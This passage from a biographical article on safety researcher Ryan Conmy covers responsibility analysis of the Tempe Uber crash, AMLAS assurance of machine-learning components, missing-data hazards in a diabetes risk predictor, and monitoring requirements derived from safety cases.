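| Poor safety culture | Uber ATG | Good practice, but no known legal duty | Not tested |
| Little government oversight | Regulators and lawmakers | No information available | None |
| Illegal crossing | Pedestrian | Legal duty | None |

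Of those who built, operated or regulated the car, the driver is the only one with a definite legal duty in the table and the only one a court held liable. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability. Ryan and colleagues regard the settlement as a missed chance to test important questions of civil liability in court.

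The first of their two diagrams shows the duties before the crash, and the second adds the failures. Inadequate risk analysis led to a poorly performing driving system, which led to a late warning. Uber also underestimated automation complacency, people's tendency to pay less attention to a machine they trust. Ryan and colleagues conclude that these failures increased the burden on the driver, but their diagram still shows her as blameworthy for insufficient monitoring.

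Their treatment of Uber is less convincing. They make the company morally responsible for its safety culture but only causally responsible for the poor risk analysis, because its staff worked under heavy pressure and could not speak freely about safety. Those conditions might excuse an individual engineer, but they are a weaker excuse for the company, which is the actor in the diagram and had created at least some of them. Public documents named no individuals, so the team could not separate individual responsibility from the company's. They also acknowledge that they already knew the investigators' findings when they drew the diagrams, so the case cannot show that the method would have found the problems in advance.

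### Human supervision

In the 2024 interview, Conmy said that AI fails in unpredictable and complex ways, so designers can't assume a human will react to a fault in time. She said they should design safety in from the start.

The Tempe crash only partly supports Conmy's view. Nobody could do much with a warning 1.3 seconds before impact, but the driver's job was to watch the road whether or not a warning came. According to BTW Media's summary, the board named the driver's failure to do so as the probable cause. An attentive driver might have saved Herzberg. Complacency supports Conmy's view better, because a company can foresee that people will stop paying attention to a system that usually works, and Uber still relied on one person as its main protection in an emergency.

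Others, including Adam Leon Smith, the chair of a group at BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, worry about having too little human oversight. But Smith also said that nobody should rely on AI in a safety-critical setting unless it makes the overall system safer in its own right. The two positions are compatible if supervision is one protection among several and the supervisor has the time and information to act.

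The team's second worked example, in which the supervisor has more time, is a tool under development at York. It predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, in the next six months. The clinician sees the prediction during a consultation and can ignore it. Ryan and colleagues applied the guide words before anyone had been harmed and found tasks that had not been assigned to any actor, including checking the general-purpose software tools for bugs that could affect the predictions.

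But many of the remedies they proposed relied on the clinician, who would have to discuss the prediction with the patient, study the tool's explanation and prioritise their own expertise. The explanation might not help much, since the same factors can have a similar influence on high-risk and low-risk results. Ryan and colleagues recognised that these extra duties could lengthen consultations and overload the clinician, and that the tool might increase the clinician's burden of risk. Porter and colleagues cite a healthcare study's more drastic proposal that, until product liability law changes, clinicians should use only tools that present information and make no recommendation.

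### Revisions in 2025

The journal version of *Unravelling responsibility for AI* works through a fictional accident at sea. A crewless cargo ship loses its connection to the operator on shore just as the operator sees another vessel in its path. The ship switches to autonomous control, but salt on its badly maintained cameras prevents it from identifying the vessel, and several of the vessel's crew die in the collision.

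Porter and colleagues argue that the failure to steer away is not morally attributable to the operator, who had no means of sending a command. The operator might still be accountable for not raising an alarm, if that was possible. The ship's owner could probably have foreseen the danger of neglecting the cameras. A lawyer might also prefer a claim about the cameras, because tracing the software's failure to a particular person or company could be extremely complicated. Porter and colleagues kept the case fairly abstract, left out regulators, and did not try to rank the causes by importance.

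*Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, a 2025 preprint by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, brings the method closer to safety practice. It replaces the two forms of moral responsibility with one, answerability. A person is answerable for something if others can reasonably ask them to justify it, and whether they deserve blame depends on their reasons. The team made the change partly because the older terms had seemed too condemnatory in discussions with practitioners, whose profession encourages people to report mistakes without fear. The journal article from the same year keeps the older terms.

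The new concept improves the analysis of the Tempe crash. Under it, Uber is answerable as an institution for the poor risk analysis, while individual employees could cite the pressure on them as a justification. The revised diagram also includes Herzberg, whom earlier diagrams left out, as a causal contributor.

The preprint's diabetes example focuses on bias. The training data contained about 20 times as many records from less deprived patients as from more deprived ones. About 15% of values were missing for the more deprived patients and about 5% for the others, so the tool may predict risk less accurately for the more deprived patients. One missed test at a clinic has almost no effect on the whole dataset. Clinic staff keep records to treat patients, not to train AI, and nobody was directly responsible for collecting suitable training data.

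Ryan and colleagues therefore add a task called "compensation for bias" and give it to the AI developer, who has the skills to estimate missing values. The developer would be answerable for doing this badly, but could justify some remaining bias by showing that they had reduced it as far as possible and told users about it. A clinician who knew of the weakness would have grounds to question a prediction for a deprived patient, but would still be answerable for a wrong diagnosis and might still become a liability sink.

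The team has not found a way to decide how much each cause contributed or when a causal contribution should make someone answerable. It also cannot prove that gaps in the data caused a particular wrong prediction, because the model's workings are opaque. Experts responded well to the approach in early discussions, but Ryan and colleagues had not yet tried it on a real system's safety case or run a formal study with industry safety engineers.

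## Present post and work on assuring machine learning

Conmy is Lloyd's Register Foundation Senior Research Fellow at the CfAA, where she researches the safety of autonomy and AI. The foundation supports her through a long-term research contract. In her 2024 interview with the University of York, she said this lets her explore many different applications. Her recent projects at the time included inspection drones, autonomous ships, clinical decision support and autonomous vehicles, all of which involved the difficulty of assuring machine-learning components.

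That interview, from 25 November 2024, is the latest dated public source for her job title. Her undated University of York staff page gives the same title and adds that she is a chartered engineer. It also lists her as a former chair of the SCSC working group, although the club's website still listed her as the group's contact in 2026. According to the University of York's *Research papers* page, she published with the centre until at least September 2025, when she co-wrote a scheme for classifying AI systems. She did not write any of the four papers listed there for 2026, but no public source records a change of role that year.

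### A flight controller trained in simulation

Conmy worked with the company Luffy AI on the flight controller of a drone for inspecting offshore wind farms. The controller learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each result and comes to favour the actions that score well. An untrained controller would crash a real drone many times, so developers usually train controllers in a simulator.

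They then often depend on the simulator for both training and testing. If its gusts are too gentle, the controller may never learn to handle strong ones, and tests in the same simulator won't reveal the weakness. Engineers call the difference between simulated and real operation the reality gap. Conmy, Mathias von Essen, Liam Shackley and McDermid addressed this problem in "Bridging the reality gap", a September 2024 paper on "assurable simulations" for the drone's controller. Conmy's golf cart tests in 2020 had already shown how misleading an unrealistic test can be.

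Conmy described the project as a real-world application of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to reinforcement learning. Her York colleague Richard Hawkins and five others had published the method as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). It has six stages, which for an inspection drone would involve roughly this work:

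1. Describe the drone, its surroundings and its hazards, and decide which safety requirements fall to the controller. One might be to keep a minimum distance from the tower.
2. Turn those requirements into something measurable for a learned model, such as the furthest it may drift from its path in a gust of a given strength.
3. Specify what the training and test data must cover, and justify the choice. For this controller, much of the data would come from simulated flights.
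4. Train the model, and record the reasons for the main design decisions.
5. Test the model on situations it did not meet in training, and keep this work independent of the development.
6. Check that the drone's actual hardware and software match what the developers assumed, repeat tests on them, and plan how to monitor the controller in use.

At the end of each stage, the engineers fill in a reusable argument pattern, and together the patterns form a safety case for the component. After a failure in stage 5, they may have to go back to collect more data or reconsider the requirements. They must also redo the first stage for each new setting. Conmy has also worked on drones for underground mines, where a crash can be dangerous even in an empty tunnel because a lithium battery can overheat and ignite methane or coal dust.

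The reality gap matters most in stage 5. In the pattern for that stage, test results support the safety requirement only if engineers can also show that the test platform is sufficiently representative of the real one. Thousands of successful simulated flights would provide little support without evidence that the simulator reproduces the conditions that make flying near a turbine dangerous.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a road-sign detector to show what such testing can establish. Engineers add increasing amounts of artificial fog to the images until the detector no longer meets its requirement, which in the example happens at 0.5 on their scale. If fog in normal operation stays below that level, they can argue that the detector is robust enough. Engineers could test a drone the same way by strengthening the simulated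 wind, but they would have to show that a given level in the simulator corresponds to real gusts.

AMLAS is an imperfect fit for a controller of this kind because it focuses mainly on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer, such as photographs labelled "stop sign". In reinforcement learning, the controller's own actions help determine which situations it meets, so there is no complete set of labelled examples to inspect beforehand. Paterson and colleagues cite an earlier application of AMLAS to a reinforcement-learning system that recommends doses for patients with sepsis. The early stages were a significant challenge because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what counted as unsafe treatment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025), which Conmy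 did not co-author, later adapted the method for reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL.

Conmy said the drone project had highlighted two difficulties: how to assure the controller across enough hazardous scenarios, and what regulatory framework would allow anyone to deploy it. Synthetic data, which developers create to represent rare and difficult situations, does not automatically solve the first, and she warned that it can bring unforeseen problems.

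### Missing data in a diabetes predictor

The diabetes tool described earlier learned from real patients' records. This avoids relying on an unrealistic simulator, but real records are incomplete. Conmy studied the consequences of this incompleteness with Habli, Berk Ozturk (also at York) and Tom Lawton of Bradford Royal Infirmary.

Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety*, examined the tool's predictions of high blood pressure. If the tool wrongly predicts a high risk, the patient may receive unnecessary medication, with side effects ranging from dizziness to severe swelling. If it wrongly predicts a low risk, the condition may go untreated and lead to a heart attack or stroke. The team could not calculate how likely an error was for each patient, so they looked for ways to reduce the risk at every stage of development and use.

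Their data came from Connected Bradford, a database of linked patient records. It held more than 42,000 rows, each representing a visit by someone with type 2 diabetes, and more than 14,000 features, or types of clinical record. A typical feature was missing over half its values, because clinics recorded different things and some patients missed appointments.

The team first cut the 14,000 features to the 20 most frequent ones related to the disease. They removed duplicate and mistyped records, filled in missing values and trained a combination of models, including neural networks. They ranked the features by their influence on the predictions. Body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height, ranked highest, and they focused on it in the safety analysis.

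The simplest way to fill in missing values, a process called imputation, is to insert the average. But if the average BMI is 30 and a clinic failed to record one patient's BMI of 45, the model would learn from a very heavy patient as if they were typical. The team instead used bag imputation, which trains additional models to predict each missing value. This should reduce the bias, but the predicted values may still be wrong.

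They then applied HAZOP guide words to the flow of data into training. Some of the results were:

| Guide word | Shortfall in the training data | Possible effect | Suggested responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | An ethnic group is missing | Poor predictions for that group, which may have a higher genetic risk | Expert review of the database; show the clinician similar cases |
| Part of | Some BMI values are missing | Poor predictions for patients with high or low BMI | Bag imputation; record BMI more consistently |
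| More | Too many patients have a high BMI | Less accurate predictions for patients with a low BMI | Choose training samples from the whole range |
| More | One ethnic group with a genetic disposition to hypertension dominates | Too many diagnoses in other groups | Expert review; show the clinician similar cases |
| Early | BMI values are out of date | The tool underestimates the risk | Use records from close to the diagnosis |

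The table lists groups the tool might serve less well, but it doesn't show how large any of these effects are, because Ryan Conmy and colleagues did not report the tool's accuracy for each group. The method is also partly circular, because the team chose which features to analyse using a model they had trained on partly imputed data. They acknowledged that a larger set of features might reveal causes of hypertension they had not considered.

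Several of the responses would also be hard to carry out. An expert could not easily check a database of this size by hand. Showing a clinician the records of similar patients would breach confidentiality unless they were anonymised, and anonymising them might make them less useful. For every shortfall, the team also listed a discussion between clinician and patient, so the clinician again had to compensate for weaknesses in the data.

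The team's clinical expert raised a more basic problem. Patients may miss appointments because they are ill with something else, so a gap in the record can itself be a warning sign. Imputation replaces that gap with a plausible number and may hide the warning. The team thought using such gaps might require a more complex model.

Conmy, Ozturk, Lawton and Habli returned to the subject with Laura Fearnley in "Does not impute!" (May 2025), on how missing data affects the predictor's performance and the ethics of using it. In the 2025 responsibility preprint, more deprived patients had fewer records and more gaps in them, which is the clearest indication of who is likely to lose out. More of these patients' information therefore has to be imputed, and from fewer examples.

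### Deciding what to monitor

Engineers write a safety case before a system enters service, so it depends on predictions about how people will use the system and how it will perform. Some of these predictions are wrong from the start, and others become wrong when the software or surroundings change. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, objected that engineers often monitor whatever information is available or rely only on their own judgement. They proposed deriving the monitoring requirements from the safety case.

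Their method resembles the "defeaters" in Adelard's templates for Dstl. For each claim, assumption and piece of evidence in the safety case, an engineer asks what could happen in operation to undermine it. The answer becomes a challenge, such as "the vehicle has changed since the tests". The engineer then identifies the counter-evidence that would make this still hypothetical challenge valid, in this case a report of a modification. For each piece of counter-evidence, the engineer decides what to monitor, how to judge it and what result should trigger a response.

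Hawkins and Ryan Conmy worked through an autonomous car that detects pedestrians and other objects. Their monitors included:

| What to monitor | Trigger | What the trigger could undermine |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed across the fleet, per 1,000 miles | More than 10% above the rate in testing | The claim that the detector meets its safety requirement |
| Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images outside the range covered in testing | The claim that the test cases were sufficient |
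| Changes to the vehicle | Notice of a modification | The claim that the test vehicle represents the real one |
| Time since camera calibration | More than six months | Claims that rely on the camera |
| Version of the detection software | An unapproved version is running | Claims about how the developers built the software |

The 10% margin gives an early warning. If the safety requirement allows two missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles and the car missed one per 1,000 miles in testing, the trigger would be 1.1 per 1,000 miles. That rate is still within the requirement but is worse than the safety case predicted.

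A trigger starts an investigation. The organisation responsible for monitoring identifies every part of the safety case that might be affected, then either justifies continued operation or acts. It might find that another sensor still detects the pedestrians the camera misses, and add that explanation to the safety case. If it has no good explanation, it might lower the speed limit, keep the cars out of certain areas or ground the fleet, and would then add the restriction to the safety case.

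The main advantage is that every monitor has a stated purpose. An engineer who wants to remove one can see which claim would no longer be monitored, and an assessor can look for claims that have no monitor. But some of the information would be difficult to collect. A computer can easily report its software version, but a car can't report a pedestrian it failed to detect. The operator would need another sensor, a human reviewer or an incident report to count such failures, and Hawkins and Ryan Conmy did not explain how to obtain a reliable total.

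The method also depends on engineers foreseeing the challenges. Paterson and colleagues describe new hazards that emerged after an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer was deployed. In one, the tool correctly reported cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. A monitor that counted only wrong diagnoses would have missed this. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy recommended regular reviews of the safety case to find additional monitors. Such reviews would help if staff reported these problems. They demonstrated the method on a simplified example and left for later work both tests by independent engineers and observation of a system in service.

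### The whole system

In the 2024 interview, Conmy said new methods must be pragmatic, scale to large systems and focus on the practical problems that matter most for safe deployment. She traced this view to her years as an assessor. Her own studies show how difficult these requirements are to meet. The diabetes team could analyse only a small fraction of the available features, and a full safety case for a car could generate far more monitors than the simplified example.

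She also argued that a robust algorithm is of little use if it becomes unsafe as part of a larger system, or if society finds it unacceptable. She believed this concern for the whole system distinguished the CfAA from AI safety groups that focus only on technical questions. The centre drew a similar conclusion from its October 2025 symposium. The centre's *From Innovation to Assurance* (2025) says engineers should consider whether a system needs AI at all before they begin AMLAS.

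Conmy and six co-authors developed a broader framework built on this principle. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Balanced, Integrated and Grounded" argument that covers an AI system's technical safety and its effects on people and society. It applies established principles of safety engineering, such as matching effort to risk, to both narrow tools and general-purpose systems built on the most advanced models. There is no public record of which parts Conmy wrote.

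She has also continued to work on particular applications. In July 2025 she and Victoria Hodge, another research fellow at the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, wrote the first of two blog posts on robots that inspect solar panels. According to the centre, they discussed why expanding solar farms need a dedicated robotics platform for reliable monitoring.

In the 2024 interview, she said she was supervising a new doctoral project on navigation systems for fully autonomous ships. The project involved the UK Hydrographic Office, which produces nautical charts, and the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, which regulates shipping safety. The plan was to use explainable AI, methods that help people understand why a model produced a result, so that the regulator could assess how well a ship navigates.

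### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Conmy said that safety engineers had traditionally concentrated on physical harm but were beginning to consider bias and even existential risk. She thought it important not to neglect immediate problems, such as misdiagnosis and accidents with autonomous vehicles, by focusing too much on what she called the "sci-fi Matrix scenario of pervasive AI".

There is a strong case for giving catastrophic risk equal or greater priority. Severity counts as well as likelihood, so even a small chance of enormous, irreversible harm can outweigh more frequent accidents. Society also could not learn from such a catastrophe and try again. The monitoring method in Conmy's paper with Hawkins lets a fleet operate until its failures pass a threshold, which is reasonable only if the first failures are tolerable.

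The case for Conmy's emphasis on present harms is that they already have victims, and that engineers can check their methods against real patients and crashes. Nobody has comparable failure rates for an AI catastrophe, so its likelihood is very hard to estimate. But a lack of data doesn't show that the risk is small, and developers may need protections in place before such data exists.

The two concerns also overlap in research on safety cases. The BIG Argument, which Conmy co-wrote, extends to the most advanced models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for such models, cites both the BIG Argument and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*.
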